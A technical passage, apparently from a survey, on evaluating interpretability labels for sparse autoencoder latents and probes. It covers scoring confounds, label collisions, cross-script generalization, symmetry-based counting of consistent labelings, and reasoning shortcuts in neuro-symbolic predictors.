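Detection is an easier task, in which the model only predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in a text. One common score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of active texts and the share of inactive texts that the model classifies correctly. With 18 of 20 active texts and 15 of 20 inactive texts correct, the score is ½ × (0.90 + 0.75) = 0.825. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

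The steering score measures how well a latent's description matches its effect on the network's output. The researcher has the network continue random texts, once with the latent's activation raised and once with the latent removed. A second language model judges whether each continuation matches the description. The score is high if the description fits the continuations with the latent raised much better than those with it removed. Boggust and colleagues use a score of this kind, which they call faithfulness.

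A scorer can sometimes get a high fuzzing score without reading the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 Small latents on Neuronpedia, a website of SAE latents and their descriptions. Neuronpedia had cropped the texts so that the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of the active examples. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. With randomly placed marks in the inactive examples, the rule's accuracy was only 0.880.

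This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it would have led to a wrong answer. Chen also tested descriptions of 49 latents on ordinary text without the cue. One model's simulation score was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contain information about the activations. But a score of 0.84 means little unless we know how a rule that ignores the description would score on the same examples.

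Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used SAEs for two language models and varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Average scores changed little. The average detection score for Pythia-160M, for example, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when the researchers drew new examples from the same collection, the ten latents with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Rewording a description affected these two scores much less, which suggests that they depend on its meaning. A single high score is therefore weak evidence for a label, and researchers who plan to rely on the label should repeat the test with other examples.

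### Why examples underdetermine a concept

Even a perfect score on a set of examples doesn't determine which concept a direction represents. Suppose a probe gives positive readings on the first two sentences below and negative readings on the next two.

| Sentence | Reading | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | positive | yes | yes |
| Water contains hydrogen. | positive | yes | yes |
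| Spiders have four legs. | negative | no | no |
| The Moon is larger than the Earth. | negative | no | no |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | not yet tested | no | yes |

The labels "true" and "widely believed" both fit all four readings, but they make opposite predictions for the fifth sentence. Testing that sentence would count against one of them, but many other concepts would still fit all five readings, so the test would not determine the label.

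Räz explains the problem using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, and its meaning. The detection methods use only part of an extension, such as a hundred pictures of airplanes, and a partial extension fits many meanings. Räz notes that a person who inspects the image regions that most strongly activate a neuron has the same difficulty. Where the person sees a plane, the network may represent a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine called this the indeterminacy of reference.

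Network dissection can also mislabel a neuron when the right label isn't available. If the segmentation program has no name for shiny tubes, a neuron that responds to them may be labeled "airplane" because no other label overlaps better with its activations. Räz compares this problem to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument in the philosophy of science, that choosing the best explanation from a list gives the wrong answer if the right one isn't on the list.

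Poorly chosen examples can also give a probe the wrong direction. In the weather network, suppose a researcher trains a probe for "hot" with hot, humid reports as positive examples and cold, dry reports as negative ones. Their activations are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), respectively. The directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0) all give readings of 2 and −2, so each separates the examples perfectly. Choosing the boundary with the widest margin gives (1, 0), which represents neither temperature nor humidity alone and gives a reading of 0 on a hot, dry report. If the researcher adds hot, dry reports as positive examples and cold, humid ones as negative examples, the widest margin gives (1, 1), the correct direction. The new examples help because they separate temperature from humidity, whereas adding more hot, humid reports with the same activation would not change the direction.

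Räz suggests two partial remedies. Researchers can use several methods with different weaknesses and trust a concept more when the methods agree. They can also build artificial datasets with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes, so that they have more control over what varies. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a flaw. For example, if hot days are always humid in the data, then probes, dissection and written descriptions could all confuse heat with humidity.

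### One label for many directions

A description can be accurate and still fail to identify a direction, because it may be equally accurate for others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens in a public set of 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had written all the labels by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 latents. (The paper's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to more than 722, and the one duplicate it mentions doesn't explain the difference, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

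We can express how much a label leaves open in bits. If n latents share a label, someone who knows only the label needs log₂ n bits to identify the right latent. This is 0 bits for a unique label and 6.66 bits for "plural nouns". The average over all N latents is

Σ (n_a / N) · log₂ n_a,

where the sum runs over the labels a, and n_a is the number of latents with label a. For the 722 latents it is 2.85 bits, as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely latents. Without any label, the uncertainty would be log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits.

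Some of this overlap may be harmless. McCann counted latents in different layers as distinct, and more than half of the repeated labels occurred in at least two layers. A network might carry one concept through several layers, in which case the same label would be right each time. Other repeated labels seem to leave out detail. The experts' notes on different "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific texts or particular positions in a sentence, which the short label omits.

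Detection scores cannot reveal the problem. If two latents have the same description and are active on the same test texts, they get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead:

1. For a latent f, find several other latents that are active on similar texts.
2. For each such latent g, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, only f is active on one text and only g on the other.
3. Have a language model rate how well each text fits the description of f.
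4. Count how often the text that activates f gets the higher rating.

If f and g both respond to plural nouns, the description "plural nouns" should score about 0.5. With eight similar latents and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. The paper doesn't test the method. Another proposal, which needs less computation, divides the detection score by the number of latents with the same label, but this would also penalize a correct label for a concept that the network represents many times. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an intermediate test, which adds texts on which the labeled latent is inactive but a latent with a similar direction is active.

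McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even more often than those written by experts. This has not been tested, and counting identical labels would miss collisions between free-form descriptions that mean the same thing in different words. When Boggust and colleagues had a language model repeatedly describe the same latent from different samples of text, one of the two standard methods gave the same wording 12.2% of the time and the other never did.

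### Labels on new languages and scripts

A label based on one kind of text may not hold for another. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so Karne could change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same.

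The study selected SAE latents of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia label described content, such as "Olympic athletes". If the label is right, the latent should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it was inactive on them.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
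|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. Part of this gap arises because the study included only latents that had already responded to the English sentence and a Russian version of it. This selection did not favor either Serbian script, so the difference between the scripts is stronger evidence. Karne suggests that the latents respond less reliably to Cyrillic Serbian because it is rare in training data, but did not test this.

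The study also checked for activity only at the last token of each sentence. A latent that responded to an athlete's name earlier in the sentence would count as a miss, so the rates may overstate how often latents fail to respond to the content at all. Even so, the labels looked accurate on the texts used to produce them and did not indicate the difference. A monitor based on a latent labeled "deception" could perform well in English tests but miss many more cases in Serbian, and its developers would have to test it in Serbian to find out.

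### Structured and multiple descriptions

Boggust and colleagues tried to make descriptions more precise by restricting them to semantic regexes, which are patterns built from a few kinds of parts, such as an exact string, all forms of a word, or any member of a category. The parts can follow one another or apply only in a given context. For example, one pattern stands for any political title followed by any last name. On 100 latents per layer from three SAEs, these patterns were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions. They were also more consistent, and the explainer produced identical patterns 33.6% of the time when given different samples of a latent's activating texts.

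The researchers also gave 24 AI experts only a latent's description and asked them to write phrases that would activate it and one similar phrase that would not. The experts did at least as well with the patterns as with ordinary descriptions on nine of 12 latents. They did worse on the other three because the patterns were too brief. For example, one pattern was "any day of the week", and many participants wrote "Monday" alone, which activated the latent only weakly because it responds to days within full sentences.

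Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that several patterns can describe the same latent, so a standard format doesn't make a label unique. Consistent descriptions can also be wrong, since a small set of allowed parts can lead the explainer to make the same mistake every time.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) question whether one description is enough for a neuron or latent. For each one, they collected 1,000 texts with high activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning and had a language model describe each group. To score a description, they had a language model write new texts that fit it and calculated the AUC, the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron or latent more than a random text does.

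| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Gemma Scope SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Earlier method with one description | 0.64 | not available |
| Output-based description | not available | 0.58 |

The best of the five descriptions did much better than the earlier method on GPT-2 XL, but the average one did not. Taking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions differ only by chance, so a fairer comparison would also give the earlier method five attempts. The output-based descriptions scored highest on the Gemma latents, although the margins of error overlap.

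If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, five descriptions may be more accurate than one, but they are harder to use in definitions that refer to one another. The statement "x₁ is the opposite of x₂" is about whole directions, and it may be true for only one of a direction's five descriptions.

### Labels that fit singly but not together

Labeling directions separately includes no check of how the concepts relate to each other. Suppose one researcher trains the "hot" probe on the hot, humid reports and the cold, dry reports, and gets the direction (1, 0). A colleague trains a "cold" probe with cold, humid reports, whose activation is (0, −2), as positive examples and hot, dry reports, whose activation is (0, 2), as negative ones. The direction with the widest margin is (0, −1).

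| Report | "Hot" probe (1, 0) | "Cold" probe (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| hot, humid | 2 | 0 |
| hot, dry | 0 | −2 |
| cold, humid | 0 | 2 |
| cold, dry | −2 | 0 |

Each probe makes no errors on its own training examples. But if hot is the opposite of cold, x₁ must equal −x₂, and the two directions are at right angles. Checking the directions against this definition shows a mistake that neither training set could show, and it requires no new labeled examples.

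Errors can also add up across labels. If k labels are each wrong on a share ε of inputs, and the errors fall on different inputs, then at least one label is wrong on a share kε of inputs. Twenty labels that are each 95% accurate could therefore leave no input on which all 20 are right. Checking relations between labels catches some errors that testing each label separately misses. For example, "true" and "false" must have opposite values, so the relation breaks whenever exactly one of them is wrong on a sentence. If both are wrong, the relation still holds, so this check cannot detect a complete swap of the two labels.

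Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, found two labels for latents of Gemma-2-9B that looked right only in isolation. The label for one latent was words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the label for the other was the word "state". Each label fit the examples for its latent. But a reviewer who compared the two sets of examples found that the first latent responded to words starting with "sta" except "state". Because "state" also starts with "sta", the labels wrongly implied that the first latent would be active whenever the second was.

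The reviewer and two other interpretability researchers used the DECODE software to sort all 16,384 latents in an SAE into five categories. These included "well explained", "noisy" and "incoherent splitting", the category for pairs such as "sta" and "state". Each researcher made between 138 and 168 judgments by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended these to the remaining latents. Incoherent splitting was rare, at 18 to 57 latents per researcher, though the software only offered pairs with similar directions for comparison.

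Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on 233 latents that at least one reviewer had diagnosed by hand. One author decided on the reference answers after seeing a language model's answers and reasons, so the reference answers are not an independent standard. The researchers scored accuracy with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each category equally.

| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
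|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One reviewer, with classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Three reviewers combined | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement from combining reviewers came from replacing the classifier's answers with more manual judgments. The reviewers' main advantage over automatic scoring was in identifying noisy latents. They found 67 to 87% of these, while automatic scoring found 10% and classified 58% as well explained. This is a case study with three reviewers and one SAE, but it supports having people compare examples directly before they rely on a label.

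Räz uses an analogy with color words to give a more general reason to consider concepts together. Languages with more color words divide the same range of colors more finely, and the boundaries of existing words can move when the number of words changes. Similarly, in a network with limited room for concepts, what one direction represents may depend on what the others represent. Räz notes that few methods exist for studying whole sets of concepts in networks.

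### When predicting activations is enough

One reply to these objections is that a label needs only to predict when a direction is active. On this view, it doesn't matter whether "plural nouns" is the direction's true meaning or whether 100 other directions share the label, as long as the predictions are right.

This is reasonable for some uses. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes each latent behind a detector of AI-written text in at most 20 words. It tests a description by having a language model predict how strongly the latent responds to each of 50 documents. Even if two latents share a description, it can help someone learn what kind of writing triggered the detector or use a latent to search a collection for texts about the Olympics. For both uses, the new texts should resemble those in the test, and the predictions should be better than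 those of a rule that ignores the description. Karne's results show that a label can fail by this standard too when the language or script changes.

A researcher who raises the activation of a "plural nouns" latent to change a model's behavior needs to know how the latent affects the output. Chen notes, citing earlier work, that a description can predict a unit's activations well enough to get a high simulation score and still miss what the unit causes.

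A label alone does not identify a particular latent. McCann argues that "the model uses a plural-noun latent to choose the verb" should be read as a claim about one of the many latents with that label. To repeat the experiment, another team needs the latent's exact location in the network.

Finally, people often use one label to draw conclusions about another. If a monitor's "true" reading is low for a sentence, its user may conclude that the sentence's negation is true. That inference depends on how the readings for the sentence and its negation are related, which testing the "true" label on its own doesn't check.

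## Counting the labelings that fit the definitions

Checking the relations between concepts can expose labels that look right individually but are inconsistent with each other. Several complete labelings may still satisfy all the relations, and we can count them for a given list of directions.

### Symmetries and matching sets

A symmetry of a theory is a reshuffling of its concepts that keeps every stated relation true. The theory "hot is the opposite of cold" has two symmetries, because we can swap hot and cold or leave both in place.

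Suppose a labeling m fits a theory exactly, so that two directions stand in a relation if their concepts do, and not otherwise. Every other fitting labeling of the same directions then comes from a symmetry s:

1. Concepts c and d stand in a relation exactly when s(c) and s(d) do, because s is a symmetry.
2. Concepts s(c) and s(d) stand in it exactly when the directions m(s(c)) and m(s(d)) do, because m fits.
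3. The labeling that gives each concept c the direction m(s(c)) therefore fits too, and different symmetries give different labelings.
4. Conversely, let m′ be any fitting labeling of the same directions. For each c, let s(c) be the concept to which m gives the direction m′(c). This s preserves every relation, so it is a symmetry.

If only one set of directions matches the theory, there are exactly as many fitting labelings as symmetries. If k sets match, there are k times as many:

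number of fitting labelings = k × number of symmetries.

If all of them are equally likely, the ambiguity in bits is log₂ k plus log₂ of the number of symmetries.

The formula gives the right count for the four weather directions, where "hot is the opposite of cold" had four realizers. Two sets of directions match the theory: {(1, 1), (−1, −1)} and {(1, −1), (−1, 1)}. The theory has two symmetries, so the formula gives 2 × 2 = 4.

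### Hot, cold, wet and dry

Now suppose we assign all four names to the four directions, with "wet" in place of "humid". As before, there are 24 labelings (4.58 bits), and eight of them (3 bits) satisfy "hot opposes cold" and "wet opposes dry". The only matching set is all four directions, so these eight labelings correspond to the theory's eight symmetries. We can swap hot with cold, swap wet with dry, and exchange the two pairs, in any combination.

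To narrow these down, we can use how often the properties occur together. Suppose the network reads ten reports from a place with wet winters:

| Report | Activation | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| cold, wet | (0, −2) | 6 |
| cold, dry | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| hot, dry | (0, 2) | 2 |
| hot, wet | (2, 0) | 0 |

Two directions "co-occur" if both have positive readings on more than half of the reports. The only two that do are (−1, −1) and (1, −1), which both have positive readings on six out of ten reports. The next table lists the eight labelings that satisfy the two definitions about opposites and shows whether each satisfies two further definitions.

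| Labeling | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Cold and wet co-occur? | Every wet report is cold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hot | cold | wet | dry | yes | yes |
| B | cold | hot | wet | dry | no | no |
| C | hot | cold | dry | wet | no | no |
| D | cold | hot | dry | wet | no | no |
| E | wet | dry | hot | cold | no | yes |
| F | dry | wet | hot | cold | no | no |
| G | wet | dry | cold | hot | no | no |
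| H | dry | wet | cold | hot | yes | no |

Adding "cold and wet co-occur" leaves A, the correct labeling, and H, which swaps cold with wet and hot with dry. The definition treats cold and wet alike, so it cannot distinguish A from H. We can rule out H by adding that every wet report is cold but some cold reports are dry, because two of the eight reports labeled wet under H are not labeled cold.

| Definitions | Labelings that fit | Number | Bits |
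|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | 24 | 4.58 |
| hot opposes cold, wet opposes dry | A to H | 8 | 3 |
| and cold and wet co-occur | A, H | 2 | 1 |
| and every wet report is cold, but not the reverse | A | 1 | 0 |

Without the co-occurrence condition, the one-way condition would leave two labelings, A and E. If every wet report is cold, then every hot report is dry, because hot is the opposite of cold and dry is the opposite of wet. Swapping wet with hot and cold with dry turns each of these statements into the other. This symmetry is easy to miss if we write down only the first statement, so we need to look for symmetries of everything that follows from the definitions.

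A labeling can be the only one that fits the definitions and still be wrong. Suppose six reports were hot and wet, two hot and dry, and two cold and dry, as in a place with hot, wet summers. Again, only one labeling would fit the same definitions, but it would be B, which calls the hot direction "cold". The definitions are false for that climate, and counting the labelings that fit them doesn't show this.

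Both factors in the formula grow quickly. A theory consisting only of n pairs of opposite concepts has 2ⁿ × n! symmetries. For ten pairs, that is about 3.7 billion, or 32 bits. Adding directions to the layer increases k. If the layer also had opposite directions for windy and calm and for sunny and cloudy, any two of the four pairs would match "hot opposes cold, wet opposes dry". There are six ways to choose two pairs, so 6 × 8 = 48 labelings would fit.

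These counts assume that each relation either holds or doesn't. In trained networks the relations hold only approximately, so a researcher has to score how closely each labeling fits.

### Padoa's method and Beth's theorem

Logicians can test whether a theory fixes one term by means of the others, using a method Alessandro Padoa described in 1900. To show that it doesn't, they find two interpretations that make the theory true, contain the same objects and agree on all the other terms, but disagree on that one.

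Labelings A and B are such a pair for the theory of two opposites. They agree on "wet", "dry" and "opposite", but "hot" names (1, 1) in A and (−1, −1) in B. Those three terms therefore don't determine what "hot" names. If the labelings must also agree on "cold", no such pair exists, because each direction has only one opposite. We can then define "hot" explicitly as the opposite of "cold".

A theory doesn't fix a term t if two of its interpretations agree on all the other terms but differ on t. In 1953 Evert Beth proved that if no such pair exists, the theory implies an explicit definition of t using only those other terms. His theorem holds for theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "some" and "every" applied to individual things.

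The final weather theory allows such definitions if we add that there are only four directions and that only one pair co-occurs. "Wet" is then the direction in that pair that is positive only when the other is positive. "Cold" is the other direction in the pair, "hot" is the opposite of "cold", and "dry" is the opposite of "wet". None of these definitions uses a weather word that we haven't already defined.

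Padoa's method and Beth's theorem concern every interpretation of a theory, but a researcher usually has only one network. If two different labelings fit that network, the measured relations leave at least one name undetermined. Even if only one labeling fits, the theory may not determine the names in every other network.

A simpler test works for a single finite list of directions. We can identify a direction from its measured relations exactly when every symmetry of those relations leaves it in place. A theory can therefore fix some of its names and leave others ambiguous. Suppose we add the concept "weather report", which each of the other four concepts implies, to the theory of two opposites. All eight symmetries leave "weather report" in place, while each of the other four moves under at least one of them, so a researcher could safely use the "weather report" label.

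### The dispute over i and −i

Philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether a symmetric swap makes a real difference. Their standard example is the two square roots of −1, i and −i. Replacing i with −i everywhere preserves addition and multiplication. For example, (2 + i)(3 + i) = 5 + 5i becomes (2 − i)(3 − i) = 5 − 5i, which is also true. Any property we can state with addition and multiplication alone therefore belongs to both roots or to neither.

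This is a problem for structuralists, who hold that a number is only a position in a structure. If i and −i have only structural properties, they share all of them. If things that share all their properties are identical, then i would equal −i, but they are different square roots of −1. John Burgess raised the problem in 1999, and Jukka Keränen developed it in 2001.

James Ladyman replied that a relation can distinguish the two square roots of −1 even if no property does. The sum of i and −i is zero, but neither root added to itself gives zero, so there must be two of them. This doesn't determine which root is i, but Stewart Shapiro thought nothing needed to. On his view, the structure has two positions for the roots, and "i" works like "x" in "let x be one of the roots", where we pick one and keep to it.

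Shapiro's answer seems right for the algebra. Physicists often describe a wave with e^(−iωt) and engineers with e^(jωt). Replacing i with −j translates one convention into the other, and the two groups agree about the waves themselves.

Some choices of label in a network are equally harmless. If two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, swapping them changes no output, so it doesn't matter which one a researcher calls "copy 1". The choice between "hot" and "cold" does matter, because their directions have opposite readings on the sunburn report. This makes the network asymmetric, even though the theory of opposites is symmetric because it includes nothing about sunburn.

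A swap makes a real difference for a network if the two labelings lead to different predictions about an input, an output or the effect of changing the activations. In that case, the researcher needs evidence from outside the definitions to choose between them; otherwise, a convention is enough.

### Reasoning shortcuts

The methods described so far find directions first and name them later, but some researchers build the names and definitions into the system before training. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network converts an input, such as a dashcam image, into named concepts, and fixed logical rules derive an answer from them. Researchers usually train it only on the correct answers, because labeling the concepts in every image is expensive. A reasoning shortcut is an unintended assignment of meanings to the learned concepts that still satisfies the rules and yields correct answers.

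*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. But if someone installs it in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are people in the road. No training example revealed the mistake because the car's rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, but it matters under the ambulance's rules, which treat them differently.

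Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a theorem that counts these assignments. Let g be the combination of concepts that is really present in an input, such as (1, 0) for a pedestrian and no red light. Let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for g, and let α(g) be the combination that the network reports. The answer is right when β(α(g)) = β(g), so the number of maps α that fit the training data is

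Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data},

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The correct map, α(g) = g, always fits, so the count is at least 1, and anything above 1 means that shortcuts exist. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues subtracts the correct map and so counts only the shortcuts.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the input determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine a single answer. The first fails if, for example, a truck hides a pedestrian. When it holds, each map α corresponds to exactly one way for a network to respond to inputs, provided that the network responds in the same way to all inputs with the same concepts. When the second holds, the best possible predictor always gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and a map achieves this exactly when it never leads to a wrong answer. The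 theorem also assumes that the rules are correct and that training reaches this optimum.

If the data include every combination and the network can learn any map, the number of labelings is the product of n_y^(n_y) over all answers y, where n_y is the number of combinations with the answer y. This is because the network can label each of these n_y combinations as any one of them without changing the answer.

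### Two rules with two concepts

Two yes/no concepts have four combinations. Each combination can map to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. The exclusive-or of the two concepts is "yes" when exactly one of them is present.

| Rule | Combinations with each answer | Maps that fit, of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | no: (0, 0), (1, 1); yes: (0, 1), (1, 0) | 2² × 2² = 16 |
| Stop if pedestrian or red light | go: (0, 0); stop: (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1¹ × 3³ = 27 |

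The 2026 overview also derives 16 maps for exclusive-or, the correct one and 15 shortcuts. For the traffic rule, it describes one shortcut that reports a pedestrian in every scene where the car must stop and another that reports a red light in each of those scenes. Both are among the 26 shortcuts that the formula gives.

Only one of those 26 shortcuts swaps the two names. Three of the 27 fitting maps assign the same combination to all three stop scenes, and 18 merge two of the scenes. The other six keep the scenes distinct, but four of these are not renamings. For example, one assigns "pedestrian and red light" to a pedestrian alone, and "pedestrian" to a scene with both. Reasoning shortcuts therefore include more than the relabelings in the weather example, because the network can change what its concepts respond to as well as their names.

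Gaps in the training data raise the count further. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can output any of the four combinations for that scene. The number of maps that fit the traffic rule then rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

### Reading each concept separately

In most of these shortcuts, the network's output for one concept also depends on the other concept. If the pedestrian output can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the red-light output only on whether there is a red light, then each concept has four possible readings (correct, reversed, always 0 or always 1), so there are only 4 × 4 = 16 maps.

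For the traffic rule, only the correct map fits. The car must go when there is no pedestrian and no red light, so each reading must be 0 when its concept is absent. The car must stop when there is a pedestrian but no red light, so the pedestrian reading must be 1 when a pedestrian is present. By the same argument, the red-light reading must be 1 when the light is red. For exclusive-or, two maps fit: the correct one and the one that reverses both concepts. The 2026 overview finds the same two maps.

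| What each learned concept can depend on | Exclusive-or | Pedestrian or red light |
|---|---|---|
| the whole combination | 16 | 27 |
| only its own true concept | 2 | 1 |
| one true concept, not necessarily its own | 4 | 2 |

The last row covers networks that read the concepts separately but may swap their names. Both rules treat their two concepts alike, so swapping the names always gives another map that fits. The smaller counts in the second row require a network whose design determines which name belongs to which part of the input. This is easy for two handwritten digits side by side, since a researcher can apply the same small network to each image. It is much harder in a street scene, where pedestrians and traffic lights can appear anywhere.

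Using the same reader for every concept can rule out even the reversal. For example, exclusive-or on three bits gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. If the shared reader turned 0 into 1, it would read 000 as 111, which gives 1 instead of 0, so it must read 0 correctly. It must also read 1 correctly, because otherwise it would read 001 as 000, which gives 0 instead of 1.

Separate reading is not enough when the data leave out too many combinations. In one task, called MNIST-EvenOdd, the predictor adds two digits but sees only certain pairs of even digits and certain pairs of odd digits. The even pairs give four equations, where α(d) is the number that the network reports for the digit d:

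α(0) + α(6) = 6, α(2) + α(8) = 10, α(4) + α(6) = 10, α(4) + α(8) = 12.

Choosing α(6) determines the other four values. All of them lie between 0 and 9 when α(6) is any number from 1 to 6, so there are six solutions. With α(6) = 5, for example, the network reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7, and every sum is still right. The odd pairs also have six solutions, which makes 36 in total. (The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives seven for each half and 49 in total, but it excludes α(8) = 3, which satisfies all four equations, and its list of exclusions leaves out two values that don't.)

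### What trained networks learn

A count shows which shortcuts are possible but not how often training produces them, so the 2023 paper measured their frequency in three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss apply the rules to probabilities, while logic tensor networks use fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth. The tasks were exclusive-or on three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, and the training data included every combination. For each method, the researchers collected 30 runs with nearly perfect answers and checked in how many the model had learned a shortcut.

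| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks | Any of them with separate reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that shortcuts are a practical problem and that separate reading helps when the data are complete. On MNIST-EvenOdd, where the data are incomplete, predictors with separate reading still learned the wrong digits. The predictor trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

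The results also show that the number of maps that fit does not determine how likely training is to find the correct one. By the product formula, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps fit the digit sums, and only one of them is correct. If all the maps were equally likely, training would essentially never find the correct one, yet about 17% of the semantic-loss runs did. The logarithm of the count, about 261 bits, equals the ambiguity only if all the maps are equally likely. The ambiguity is lower if training produces some maps more often than others.

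A network can also divide its probability among several maps. In a scene with a pedestrian, it could give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6 and "red light" 0.4, and the car would still stop with certainty. For methods that apply the rules to probabilities, any mixture of fitting maps also fits, so if two maps fit, infinitely many mixtures do too. The 2026 overview reports that if only the correct map fits, there are no mixed shortcuts either, under the theorem's assumptions. The system must also apply the rules in such a way that dividing probability between combinations with different answers never makes an answer as certain as committing to one combination would. The methods based on probabilities meet this condition, as do some that use fuzzy logic.

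In realistic tasks the counts can be enormous. BDD-OIA is a set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. According to the 2023 paper, 1¹ × 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ maps, roughly 10⁶⁹¹, fit the rules about moving forward and stopping. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 out of 100 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. The same concept network scored 60.3 when trained on labeled concepts, so the difficulty of reading the images explains only part of the gap.

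### The counting tool in rsbench

Once a task restricts which maps a network can learn, the product formula no longer applies. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying shortcuts, which includes a counting tool called countrss. The tool takes only the rules and the combinations in the training data as input, so a researcher can use it before training a model.

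The tool represents each map as a table of 0s and 1s that shows which true value leads to which learned value. It then writes one logical formula requiring that each true value lead to a single learned value and that the rules give the right answer for every combination in the data. A model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions, gives the number of maps. The researcher can add further requirements, such as separate reading or known labels for some concepts.

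Bortolotti and colleagues tried the tool on two rules with three bits. "And" answers 1 only if all three bits are 1.

| Training data | And | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| all eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| one example with the answer 1 | 48 | 192 |
| one example with the answer 0 | 336 | 192 |

We can reproduce these numbers by hand if each learned bit depends on a different true bit. There are six ways to match the learned bits with the true ones and four ways to read each bit, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 candidate maps. With complete data, "and" requires every bit to be read correctly, which leaves six maps, one for each matching. Exclusive-or still holds if the network reverses any two bits. The network can therefore reverse none or any two of the three bits, which gives four options for each matching and 6 × 4 = 24 maps. These maps are exactly the symmetries of each rule, as in the weather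 example. Each count includes the correct map, so the number of shortcuts is one lower.

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that exclusive-or is more ambiguous than "and" when the data are complete. That ranking depends on which maps the network can learn. If it can learn any map, the product formula gives 7⁷ = 823,543 for "and" and 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 for exclusive-or. The tool's counts also leave out shortcuts that mix concepts, such as a "red light" concept that also responds to pedestrians. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the network reads each concept separately.

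In a related experiment, DeepProbLog learned exclusive-or on four bits, using a separate reader for each bit. Over five runs, it gave the right answer 99% of the time but read only 51% of the bits correctly. If each reader's output depends only on its own bit, eight maps from actual bits to read bits fit the definition of exclusive-or, one for each way to reverse an even number of bits. Six of the eight reverse exactly two bits, so a network that learns one of those six reads half of the bits correctly.

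The tool relies on the same two assumptions as the counting theorem and covers every rsbench task except BDD-OIA. The number of candidate maps grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so the tool uses approximate counting for the more complex tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. The tool also requires exact rules that connect the concepts to known answers. A researcher with only a language model's activations and a few relations between "true", "false" and "not" would first have to supply such rules.

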